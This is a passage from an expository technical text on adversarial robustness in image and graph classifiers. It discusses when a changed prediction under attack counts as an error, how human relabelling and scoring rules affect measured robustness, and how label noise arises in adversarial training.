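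The network agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand, about as often as if it had guessed among ten digits. Both results are close to what a network that never changed its answer would get, since people had relabelled 37% of the first set and 88% of the second.

The proof is sound, but it covers only the network's answer. The assumption that the original label stays correct everywhere within 0.4 is false. If some alteration within the limit turns a certified 3 into a 5, the network must still answer "3", which is now an error. A weak attack can't explain this insensitivity, because the proof covers every alteration within the limit.

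### Features that are too robust

Surprisingly, the network classifies ordinary digits correctly even though its prediction stays the same under changes that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues explain how training can produce such a network using a small classification task, adapted from the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues.

Each example has a hidden class $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The first feature is $x_1 = z/2$, and its sign alone decides the true label. The second feature, $x_2$, is either $+1$ or $-1$. In the world at large it is nearly useless, matching the class 50.5% of the time when a parameter $k$ of the model is 100. But the people who assemble a dataset tidy it up, and tidying can strengthen accidental correlations. Suppose that $x_2$ matches the class in 99% of the examples in the dataset. (The full model has many weak features and a few wrong labels too,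 which this example can ignore.)

Take an example with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, whose true class is $+1$. An attacker shifts $x_1$ by 0.6 and leaves $x_2$ alone:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | True class | Answer of a model that uses $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| After | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

The true class has changed and the model's answer has not, so the altered example is an invariance-based adversarial example.

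Suppose the attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.99. A model that uses the sign of $x_2$ has a robust accuracy of 99%, because the attacker can't flip that sign. A value of 1, for example, stays positive when it falls by 0.99. A model that uses the sign of $x_1$ follows the true rule exactly, but its robust accuracy is 0% because any shift above 0.5 can flip that sign. Training for robustness to shifts this large therefore selects the wrong rule, which also has the higher robust accuracy on the test set because $x_2$ is just as predictive there.

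In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust feature was also the one that a person could plausibly see. Here, a feature can be hard for an attacker to change but have nothing to do with what defines the object.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example of such a feature in MNIST. An 8 needs more ink than most digits. In handwriting generally, differences in pen thickness and writing size would obscure this, but MNIST digits are centred, straightened and similar in size, so the amount of ink predicts an 8 fairly well. A count of pixels brighter than 0.5 is also robust to changes of 0.4.

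The dataset's tidiness also explains why training doesn't correct the model. A network cannot fit its training data robustly within a given budget if two digits of different classes are closer to each other than that budget. Two MNIST digits usually have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so their L-infinity distance is close to 1 and a budget of 0.4 rarely causes a conflict. The altered digits that would expose the error never occur in the dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect they wouldn't occur in an infinitely large version of it either.

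If the dataset varied $x_2$ at random, the model would have to use $x_1$. Data augmentation does something similar for images by adding altered copies with the same labels. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotated and shifted each digit slightly, then changed its pixel values within a budget of up to 0.4. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew, which is expected if the network can no longer rely on accidental regularities. The networks also agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

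### Whether handwritten digits are a special case

All of these measurements come from MNIST, a set of small, nearly black-and-white pictures of digits, with perturbation limits of 0.3 and 0.4. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is about 0.03. A few grey strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, but turning a cat into something else would require changing its fur, ears and background together. The results so far may therefore show only that researchers chose unreasonable limits for MNIST.

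Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task for which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. They expect the same errors on other tasks once models for those tasks become robust enough, and they identify several kinds of photographs that already meet the conditions for these errors.

The simplest cases involve small objects. An object that covers 12 × 12 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph has 432 colour values. Changing each by 0.5, which is enough to paint over the object, produces an alteration with an L2 length of about 10.4. Noise of the same length, spread over the whole photograph, changes each value by only about 7/255. If a model's output stays the same under all alterations of that length, it also stays the same when the object is painted over. In an example from the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, a tennis ball disappears from a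 photograph, leaving a strawberry. This alteration has an L2 length of 23.2, which is smaller than the 24.3 of an alteration that is nearly invisible. Jacobsen and colleagues concede that the case is ambiguous because the original photograph contained both objects.

L-infinity budgets have the same weakness, since a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. Tramèr and colleagues also mention two CIFAR-10 defences meant to resist changes of 32/255. Sharif and colleagues had already misled people with smaller changes, so those defences may well be too invariant.

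These examples show that moderate alterations can change what a photograph depicts, but the budgets they require are larger than usual. With an L2 budget of 3, an attacker who changes colour values by 0.5 can repaint 12 pixels, and the standard L-infinity limit for ImageNet is a quarter of what was needed in the cat example. The examples also do not show that any particular robust model keeps its old answer. Tramèr and colleagues say that the trade-off is not yet apparent on such tasks because the models are not robust enough.

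Bartoldson and colleagues later found deceptive images within the standard limit. Their model changed its answer on all of them, so none is an invariance-based example for that model. Another robust model might still give some of them the original label, and those would be invariance-based examples for it. Running other models on the same images would test this with little effort, because the human labels already exist.

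### Large alterations to photographs

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, searched for excessive invariance on ImageNet directly. Where PGD moves along the input gradient to change the answer, their method moves across it to keep the answer. It starts from a source photograph, such as a goose, and heads towards a target photograph, such as a Scottish terrier. If $v$ is the direction from the current image to the target and $g$ is the gradient of the loss for "goose", each step is

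$$\eta\left(v - \frac{v\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

The subtraction removes the part of the movement that would change the loss, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A small correction then raises the model's confidence in "goose" again. The search stops if that confidence falls too far below its starting value. Since the gradient is only one of 150,528 directions, the subtraction removes very little of the movement towards the terrier at each step.

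The search succeeded for almost any pair of photographs, on both ordinary and robust networks. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the results for about 1,000 source photographs with five targets each. The robust networks were adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The L2 lengths in the table are converted from the published root-mean-square differences for a 224 × 224 image.

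| Network | Structural similarity to the target (1 = identical) | L2 distance to the target | Mean confidence in the source class on the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.990 | about 3 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.915 | about 11 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.973 | about 4 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.898 | about 18 | 0.73 |

The last column refers to the straight line from the source photograph to the final image. The ResNet-50 networks assigned high confidence to "goose" all along that line, even though the final image looks like a dog. So the two images lie in one connected region of images that the networks classify as "goose".

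These images would not count as invariance-based adversarial examples under the bounded definition of Tramèr and colleagues, because they differ from the goose about as much as any two photographs do. They are close to the terrier, however. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image is a terrier photograph with a change of length 3 that makes the network classify it as a goose, which is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. The study therefore reveals more about the shape of a network's classes than about a new way to fool it.

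It also reports mixed results on robust training. Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled images from the triangle between a source photograph and two final images. The robust ResNet-50 had a mean confidence of 0.83 in the source class there, against 0.56 for the ordinary one. For DeiT-S, a network that uses self-attention, the figures were 0.59 for the robust version and 0.68 for the ordinary one, and its final images contained visible traces of the source. The researchers judged the images' appearance by automatic measures and their own inspection, so a human study is still needed to establish the labels.

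Other experiments suggest that robust training reduces excessive invariance in a network's inner layers. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Engstrom and others that robust networks rarely produce nearly the same internal output for images of different classes, and Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made model metamers more recognisable. These findings are compatible with the results on digits, which concern only the predicted class within a fixed perturbation budget, because a new stroke can change the output of the inner layers without changing the predicted class.

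### A task with a known true label

Every test on images depends on people to supply the new label. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this by studying artificial networks of linked items, where the correct class of each item can be calculated. Each item belongs to one of two classes, and its features depend on that class. Items in the same class are more likely to be linked. An attacker adds or removes a few of an item's links, and a graph neural network has to classify the item from its features and links.

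Gosch and colleagues chose all the probabilities, so they could compute the most likely class before and after an attack and use it in place of a human label. Suppose an item of class A is four times as likely as an item of class B to link to another item of class A, and the reverse holds for links to class B. If we ignore an item's features and the links it lacks, two links to class A give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of A. Adding three links to class B multiplies the odds for B by 64, so B is now favoured by 4 to 1. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it still predicts A.

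Gosch and colleagues found that, for most nodes in a graph, the commonly used attack budgets allow many changes that alter the node's most likely class. Every graph neural network they tested was over-robust, meaning that it kept some predictions that should have changed with the class. These predictions made up a considerable part of the robustness measured by standard tests. The same models were also vulnerable to attacks that left the correct class unchanged. The researchers prove that, for a newly added node, a classifier can avoid both kinds of error and still be as accurate as possible, provided that the definition of an error accounts for the change of class.

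## When a changed prediction is an error and when it is correct

A model calls a photograph a cat, and after an attack it calls the altered photograph a dog. Robustness benchmarks count the new answer as an error, on the strength of a short argument:

1. The photograph showed a cat, so "cat" was the right answer.
2. The attack did not change what the photograph shows.
3. Therefore "cat" is still the right answer.
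4. The model now answers "dog", so it is wrong.

A changed prediction is an error if the original image's label is correct, the perturbation preserves the true label, and the model predicts a different one. The dataset's label supports the first condition, and anyone can check the third by running the model. Researchers who use Lp attacks usually infer the second from the size of the perturbation budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this use of a norm "label propagation", because every point close enough to a labelled image receives the same label.

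### The premise that the label survived

Some papers build step 2 into the definition of an adversarial example. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, require that an oracle would still unambiguously assign the altered image to its original class. They add that attacks on robust models tend to fail this requirement when the L2 budget is large enough, because the true class has changed or become ambiguous. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) calls a source of perturbations label-preserving up to a tolerance, and notes that researchers usually assume a tolerance of zero without saying so.

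Even if an attack changes some true labels, it can still be possible to prove that the model made errors. Suppose that an attack flips a model's correct answers on 20 of 100 images and changes the true label of 7 of the 100. At most 7 of the 20 new answers can be right, so at least 13 are errors. If the attack changes the true label of 25 images instead, all 20 new answers could be right.

The size of an alteration is a poor guide to whether the true label changed. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the robust digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues by changing only the background, which they defined as the pixels more than two steps away from any bright one. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A norm limit large enough to permit these changes would also permit pictures of other digits. The true labels stayed the same because the attack left the strokes alone, which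 can't be determined from a norm limit.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) states the premise statistically. The altered image counts as an adversarial example only if the original label $y$ is still its most probable label:

$$F(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid x') > p(y'\mid x') \;\text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

This definition can conflict with what people see. In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacked example is statistically much more likely to belong to the new class, so the changed prediction is correct under the definition. But a person who could see only the one strong feature would call it an error.

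Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, also take the best possible classifier as their standard, and ask how far from each image a model's answer ought to stay the same. Write $B_F(x)$ for the largest ball around $x$ in which the model $F$ gives a single answer, and $B_*(x)$ for the same thing with the best possible classifier. Their loss is

$$\ell(F,x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[F(x)\neq y \;\text{ or }\; B_*(x)\not\subseteq B_F(x)\big]$$

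A changed prediction is unjustified inside $B_*(x)$ but is not penalized outside it. The radius of this region varies with $x$. In the paper's example, two points of different classes lie 0.2 apart in one region, and two others lie 1.1 apart in another. A single radius of 0.1 suits the first pair but is far too small for the second, where 0.55 would be reasonable. A radius that is too large does more harm than one that is too small. The paper describes a task with clearly separated classes in which the best robust classifier and the best ordinary classifier disagree on half of all cases once the radius exceeds a critical value.

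Nobody has the best possible classifier for photographs, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius as a fraction, typically half, of the distance to the nearest training example of another class. For the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison, that gives an L2 radius of 1.4, the distance at which the two digits blend. The estimate works less well for ImageNet, where photographs are typically about 130 apart. Even if the nearest photograph of another class were only half that far away, the radius would be about 32, and people relabel many photographs attacked at 30. The estimate measures distances between photographs in the dataset, but an attack can make an image look like a dog with a much smaller change than it would take to reach a real photograph of one.

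### The reverse argument

If step 2 fails and people see a dog after the attack, the model's answer of "dog" is correct, because the right label for a picture is what people see in it. The benchmark then marks a correct answer as an error. This is the outcome called a shared change earlier.

One objection is that it seems odd to count a model's label as correct because people agree with it when the attacker chose that label. A targeted attack searches for an image that the model classifies as a dog, so the model will output "dog" whether the result looks like a dog or like static.

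The attack forced the model's answer, but it did not force people to agree. The same search through an ordinary network produces pictures in which people still see the original animal. If a picture shows a dog, "dog" is a correct description however the picture was made. But the model's answer does not prove that it is good at recognising dogs, because the attack was designed to produce that answer. Evidence of that ability has to come from models that the attack did not use, such as the sister network of Gaziv and colleagues or the 17 additional models of Reznik and colleagues, which agreed with people more often than chance but less often than people agreed with one another.

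People may also see a third class. If the original image was a cat, the model predicts "dog" and people see a frog, the model is wrong by both the original label and the human label. The reverse argument doesn't cover this case because its first step is false. A change in the true label doesn't by itself make the model's new prediction correct, so scoring requires comparing that prediction with the new human label for each image.

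When an image is ambiguous, no class is correct. An ordinary classifier still has to choose one, so choosing "dog" is hardly a mistake in itself, but the probability it assigns can be wrong. For a brown smear, 99% for "dog" is overconfident, whereas 30% for "dog" and 25% for "cat" is not. Augustin and colleagues measured overconfidence on photographs that belonged to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An adversarially trained network gave its top class an average probability of 55%. A network that they had also trained to give low confidence on other photographs averaged 34%, where equal probabilities for all classes would be 10%. The result shows that overconfidence is a separate fault that training can reduce, though these photographs differ from attacked images that people can't recognize.

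The last difficulty is that if 70% of viewers press "dog" when the only other button is "cat", some of them may have seen neither. Experimenters can partly address this by asking people how sure they are. When Reznik and colleagues did so, the majority answer of the other nine viewers matched a person's choice about 93% of the time when that person was certain, compared with 85–87% over all answers. But their viewers could not answer "neither", and someone can be certain that a shape looks more like a lion than a race car without thinking that it is a lion, so an "unsure" button is still necessary.

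With those conditions, the reverse argument holds only for images on which people who were free to say "unsure" mostly name the same class as the model. Such images were a minority of the failures that Bartoldson and colleagues examined, even under a looser rule. The argument also relies on its second step, that the right label is what people see, which is false for some uses of a classifier.

### What the classifier is for

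Suppose someone covers a stop sign with a printed picture of a speed-limit sign. Drivers see a speed-limit sign. A self-driving car's classifier also labels the sign "speed limit", and the car crosses the junction without stopping.

If a stop sign has been altered to look like a speed-limit sign, a classifier that answers "speed limit" describes the picture correctly. But the picture no longer shows whether traffic has to stop there, which is what the car's owner wanted to know. Training the classifier to answer "stop" would not help, because it would then misread genuine speed-limit signs. The failure is in the driving system, which let one camera's reading decide whether the car stops. A map of known stop signs or a rule to slow down at every junction could catch the failure.

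If the attacker had used a few small stickers that drivers ignore, the classifier's answer would be wrong by every standard, and a more robust classifier might prevent the crash. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that real attackers would do this, because covering the sign with another one, putting a bag over it or knocking it down is easier than computing a subtle alteration and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A sign lying flat on the ground defeats the system without any labelling error. Designers have to plan for such cases anyway, since signs blow over in the wind and pedestrians wear shirts printed with road signs.

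Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to do:

- An indistinguishable perturbation must look identical to a given starting image.
- A content-preserving perturbation may be obvious, as long as the image still shows the same thing.
- A non-suspicious input may be anything that looks real to a person.
- A content-constrained input may be anything that delivers some content, such as an advertisement in a spam email.
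- An unconstrained input may be anything at all.

Only the first two guarantee that the original label survives. In 2018 they could not find a convincing real case of the first, although it most closely matches the small-budget attacks that most papers study. An attacker who has to preserve the content usually does so because the attack would otherwise be pointless. The table applies this to four of their examples, with the last column inferred from each attacker's goal.

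| Attack | What the operator wants to know | If the alteration also fools people |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated stream of a boxing match, altered to escape a copyright filter | Whether the stream shows the match | The attack fails, because viewers can't follow the match |
| Impostor at a guarded checkpoint with face recognition | Who the person is | The attack works better, because the guard is fooled too |
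| Altered cheque | How much the account holder agreed to pay | The attack works better, because a bank teller who checks the image sees nothing wrong |
| Covered stop sign | Whether traffic must stop | The attack succeeds |

For the boxing match, the operator wants to know what people see in the picture, so an alteration that changes both the human label and the model's answer is harmless. In the other three cases, the operator wants to know a fact about the world that people may get wrong from the picture. An impostor with a good enough mask looks like the person he is imitating, so the guard and the classifier both describe his appearance correctly but misidentify him. Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker to prefer such a mask to glasses that fool only the classifier.

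When the label a system needs for its purpose differs from what the picture shows, a changed prediction can be correct as a classification of the picture and still be an error for a system meant to stop cars or keep people out. The original label is the right standard for judging the system, even when nobody can see it in the picture, but failing that standard is not evidence that the classifier recognizes images poorly.

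### When changing the class is the aim

Research on counterfactual explanations uses the same computation as adversarial attacks but treats the changed class as a useful result. A counterfactual explanation tells someone how an input would have to differ for a model to give another answer. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a bank's software that refuses a loan. A useful explanation might be that the applicant would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. If she discovers that claiming two more pets than she has would also get her the loan, she has found an adversarial example.

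The same optimisation can produce both:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') + \lambda\, d'\big(F(x'),\, y_{\text{desired}}\big)$$

The first term keeps the new input close to the old one, the second brings the model's output close to the desired answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For images, Augustin and colleagues use a version with a fixed budget, where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the desired class $t$:

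$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; p_t(z)$$

This is equivalent to a targeted attack. One of their examples is a doctor who wants to see how an X-ray would have to look for the model to change its diagnosis. The altered X-ray is useful only if it shows signs of the other diagnosis. With an ordinary network, the result would be the same X-ray with faint noise, so they regard robustness as a requirement for such explanations.

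Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are "formally equivalent" and differ only in the meaning of the changed features. For example, a higher salary is meaningful to an applicant, but a list of pixel changes is not. Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that gives the true label for every image that has one. Optimisation can still find a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, which helps explain how the classifier distinguishes the two digits. Because the classifier never mislabels an image, it has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be.

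The reply is sound, but part of the original claim still holds. The formula does not include the true label, so someone has to look at the result to tell whether the changed prediction is an error or correct. Freiesleben also notes that some inputs have no true label, either because experts disagree or because the input is unrealistic. His test for misclassification cannot be used to decide whether predictions on those inputs are wrong.

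A counterfactual is faithful to the model, including its errors, so a readable one doesn't show that the model is right. For example, Santurkar and colleagues' classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky. A picture with added sky would have explained that model well, even though it would have been a bad picture of a horse.

Whether a changed prediction is an error also depends on how much the image was changed. Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the closest input that gets a different answer, which puts it just past the model's boundary. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, people needed about twice the perturbation that a sister network did, so they would probably still see the original class in such an image, and the closest counterfactual would usually be an adversarial example too. Augustin and colleagues' formula maximizes the model's confidence within the perturbation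 budget, which can alter the picture enough for people to change their answer.

Their paper reports that features of the desired class already appear in CIFAR-10 images at an L2 budget of 1.0, and it questions whether anyone should demand robustness beyond that. Yet it also counts changed predictions at that budget as failures. Under AutoAttack, its most robust network kept the original label on only 44% of test images. Some of the other images may show the new class clearly enough that the changed prediction is correct. The researchers themselves judged the images, so the number is unknown.

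### Five ways to score the answer

Each view of the changed answer leads to a scoring rule, and an invented test shows how the rules differ. An attack has altered 100 photographs of cats. Of these, 70 still show a cat, 20 now clearly show a dog, and 10 are ambiguous, with half of viewers choosing "cat" and half "dog". One model always answers "cat" and another always answers "dog". A third follows the majority of people, and on the ambiguous images it answers "cat" five times and "dog" five times, or "unsure" if the rule allows it.

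| Scoring rule | Always "cat" | Always "dog" | Follows people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original label | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Discard the 30 invalid images | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Relabel the 20 dogs, discard the 10 ambiguous images | 78% | 22% | 100% |
| Credit each answer with the share of people who gave it | 75% | 25% | 95% |
| Allow "unsure" (+1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 if unsure) | +40 | −60 | +90 |

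In the last row, naming any class for an ambiguous image counts as wrong. The 95% in the fourth row is the highest score any model could get.

Scoring predictions against the original label rewards a model for never changing its answer. This rule is right when the task is to recover a fact that the attack has hidden, as with the stop sign. When the task is to say what a picture shows, a developer can exploit the rule by making the model insensitive to changes that matter. This is how a certified digit classifier came to disagree with people about most hand-altered digits. The designer of an attack can also exploit the rule, because destroying the object counts as a success.

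Discarding invalid images removes failures that no model could reasonably avoid. It also gives the first and third models the same perfect score, because images that have turned into dogs are discarded whether or not the model recognized the change. The score also depends heavily on who decides which images are invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues inspected only the images that their model got wrong, so every image they removed was a failure. Given their totals, declaring another hundred failures invalid would raise the score by about 0.9 points. Evaluators can guard against this by showing raters a mix of failures, successes and unaltered photographs without telling them which is which.

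Relabelling rewards agreement with people and penalises both kinds of error, but it can miss errors when the attack is large. If a model switches from "cat" to "dog" slightly before people do, a small attack can expose the error, while a larger one changes the picture so much that people see a dog too. The model then scores better under the stronger attack. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. A developer could produce it deliberately by testing only with very large budgets. The evaluator should therefore save the image at several points along the attack, have people label each one, and count the model as wrong if it disagrees with them at any point. Saving five points per image would require five times as many labels.

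Scoring against the spread of answers avoids the need for a single label. If $q_k$ is the share of people who choose class $k$ and $p_k$ is the model's probability for it, the choice of formula matters a great deal. Suppose that 60% of people see a cat and 40% a dog:

| Model's probabilities | $\sum_k q_k p_k$ (higher is better) | $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.52 | 0.67 |
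| 99% cat, 1% dog | 0.60 | 1.85 |

The first formula gives a better score to the overconfident model, while the second is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. The second can still mislead if the shares are unreliable. With ten viewers per image, a true share of 50% can easily be measured as 30% or 70%. The evaluator's choice of viewers, viewing time and response buttons also affects the shares.

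A graded score can reveal agreement that a count of matching answers misses, as Reznik and colleagues found. Besides counting matches, they ranked each person's answers by confidence and each model's by strength of preference, then gave more weight to agreement on answers that ranked high for both. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1. On the pictures designed to set them against another model, their two convolutional models had matched people only at chance level, but they now scored 0.10 and 0.15, slightly but reliably above zero. The scores of the two self-attention models were not reliably different from zero. The 17 additional models scored between 0.28 and 0.52 on the full set of pictures, well below the 0.74 achieved by predictions from other people's answers.

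The option to abstain suits ambiguous images best, since "unsure" is what a careful person would say. Its effect depends on the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ and "unsure" earns nothing, a model that knows it has a probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% when $c = 1$ and 90% when $c = 9$. Robust networks often give the correct class a probability of only 60–70%, even on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so at the 90% threshold they would refuse to classify many ordinary photographs unless someone first rescaled their probabilities.

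A model can exploit this rule by answering "unsure" whenever an image looks attacked, even if people can read the image easily. A model that always answers "unsure" scores 0 in the test above, which beats the model that always answers "dog". Such a model would still be unsafe in a car, because an attacker could stop traffic just by making it answer "unsure". The rule should therefore penalize abstaining on images that people find clear.

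Attackers can also raise a model's confidence. Augustin and colleagues altered unrelated photographs within an L2 budget of 1.0 to make CIFAR-10 networks as confident about them as possible. An adversarially trained network then gave a genuine test image more confidence than an altered unrelated one only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. For a network trained to give low confidence on unrelated photographs, the figure was 84%. An evaluation that allows abstention has to include attacks of this kind, because a model that abstains on unaltered unrelated images may still classify altered ones with high confidence.

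## Training a classifier when the attack can change the label

Adversarial training uses the images' original labels, just as robust accuracy does when a finished model is evaluated. If an attack turns a photograph of a cat into a picture of a dog, the training program still labels the picture "cat" and adjusts the model's parameters to make it predict that label.

### A wrong label in the training loss

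Suppose the model gives the altered picture an 80% probability of being a dog and a 10% probability of being a cat. The cross-entropy loss for the label "cat" is then about 2.3, and would fall to about 0.1 if the probability of "cat" rose to 90%. Training therefore weakens the model's response to the muzzle and ears that the attack has drawn. But the training set also contains real dogs with similar muzzles and ears, and their labels strengthen the same response. To fit both kinds of picture, the model must use something else that separates them, such as remnants of the cat. Otherwise it becomes less confident about both.

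A common variant of adversarial training, TRADES, uses the original label only for the unaltered image:

$$L(f(x),y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's list of probabilities, KL measures how much two such lists differ, and $\beta$ weights the second term. This loss trains the model to give the altered image the same answer as the original. If the model has learned that the original is a cat, it therefore learns to label the altered image "cat" too, even when that image looks like a dog.

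*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* illustrates the conflict with a frog that partly resembles a deer after an attack at 16/255. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81.1% to 64.9%. TRADES fell from 80.5% to 75.3% on the same images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 49.4% to 35.1%.

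Wrong labels may not be the whole cause. The same paper cites earlier work in which training at large budgets went badly because the loss stopped improving very early. Accuracy can also drop after a much smaller increase in the budget. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tests ReBAT, a method for balancing accuracy and robustness, with a budget that rises from 8/255 to 10/255 partway through training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only slightly, from 50.7% to 50.9%.

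There is little direct evidence about the training images. Bartoldson and colleagues show one photograph of a horse after the ten-step attack they used in training, and describe the result as a dog, a horse or something between the two. They suggest removing such images during training, but didn't count them.

Having people relabel every attacked training image is impractical. Their best network trained on about 500 million artificial images. Kang and colleagues paid 20 cents per picture for four labels, and at that price, labelling one attacked version of each image would cost about $100 million. Training would also have to wait for the labels, because each attack depends on the current model. Labelling a random sample of 2,000 attacked training images would cost $400 and would show how often the attacks change the true label.

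### Copied labels as noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat the mismatch as label noise, the usual name for wrong labels in a training set. They assume that every image has a true distribution over labels, such as 90% cat and 10% dog. An attack shifts this distribution, but training keeps the old label. If an attack moves 10% of the probability away from "cat" on every picture of a cat, the effect is the same as having at least 10% wrong labels, even though "cat" is still the best single answer for each picture and the human label hasn't changed.

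They also prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

In this formula, $q$ is the average true probability of the given label before the attack, $L$ limits how steeply that probability can change, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvature. For small budgets, the bound grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every original image had one certain label, $q$ would be 1 and the bound would not guarantee any noise. The proof also assumes that the probability curves upwards in every direction around an image, which is a strong assumption in 3,072 dimensions.

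The experiments are more persuasive. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images rises and then falls as training continues. Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, kept the original labels, and trained an ordinary network on the fixed result. When the attack strength was 16/255, this network clearly overfitted. A network trained on the unaltered images didn't, and neither did one trained on images with random noise as strong as 80/255. This fits the idea that the attacks, unlike the noise, had made original labels inaccurate, although nobody inspected the images to check.

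### Soft labels

Their remedy replaces the single label with a soft label, a list of probabilities:

1. Train a robust model in the usual way.
2. Train a second model, and attack each of its training images.
3. Give the attacked image to the first model, and flatten its probabilities by dividing the class scores by a "temperature" $T$ before applying softmax.
4. Mix the result with the original label, giving the first model's probabilities a weight of $\lambda$, and use the mixture as the second model's target.

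For CIFAR-10, the procedure gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. Suppose the first model classifies an attacked image of a cat as 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% deer. After flattening and mixing, the target is about 46% cat, 42% dog and 12% deer, so the second model is no longer trained to ignore the dog's features.

Robust accuracy peaked at 47.4% during ordinary adversarial training and fell to 41.4% by the end. With soft labels, it peaked at 49.1% and ended at 48.8%. Soft labels led to similar improvements on CIFAR-100 and a third dataset.

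This method uses the first model's probabilities in place of human judgments. Dong and colleagues argue that a robust model's probabilities are close to the true ones, but their guarantee is useful only when many training images lie close together. If each image is too far from the others to share a small region with any of them, the bound on the error exceeds 4 for ten classes at 95% confidence, although the error can't be larger than 1. The procedure chooses $T$ and $\lambda$ by how well the mixture predicts the labels of attacked validation images. The paper's checklist marks the questions about human participants as not applicable, so those labels presumably came from the original images too. The soft labels may work well for training even if they don't match what people see.

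Other methods adjust labels during a single training run. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes one called SAT, which revises each example's label in every pass through the data.

### Oracle-aligned training

Soft labels treat every attacked image alike. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* proposes separate treatment for alterations that change the label and alterations that preserve it. With a final budget of 16/255, its procedure, oracle-aligned adversarial training, runs as follows:

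1. For the first three quarters of training, use ordinary targets while the budget grows from 4/255 to 12/255.
2. Then alternate between two kinds of training step as the budget grows to 16/255.
3. In one kind, run PGD with a budget of at least 16/255 to get a strong alteration $\hat\delta$, and cut it back to the current budget. Train the model to answer $\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x+\hat\delta)$ on the weaker version.
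4. In the other kind, make an attack that raises the loss but keeps the picture similar to the original. Train the model to give the same answer as on the original.

Suppose the model gives the original picture 80% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and the strongly altered one 10% and 70%. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the target for the picture in between is 66% frog and 18% deer, which allows the model to respond a little to the antlers.

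Step 3 uses the model's own prediction on the strong attack in place of a human label, relying on the tendency of attacks on robust models to produce recognisable objects. Step 4 uses LPIPS, an automatic similarity measure that agrees fairly well with people's judgements of how alike two pictures look. LPIPS is normally computed with an ordinary network, but that failed to separate the two kinds of alteration, so the procedure uses an averaged copy of the robust model in training. The paper explains that labelling attacked images by hand is too expensive during training, and it includes sample pictures for readers to inspect.

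The procedure also assumes that changes up to 12/255 are too small to see. Bartoldson and colleagues later found deceptive images at 8/255, so some wrong labels probably remain in the first three quarters of training.

On a large network, oracle-aligned training reached 58.0% AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier method, and accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same. At 16/255, accuracy rose from 30.9% to 35.3% against two attacks that don't use gradients and, according to the paper, should preserve labels.

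A comparison on a smaller network shows what the special treatment contributes:

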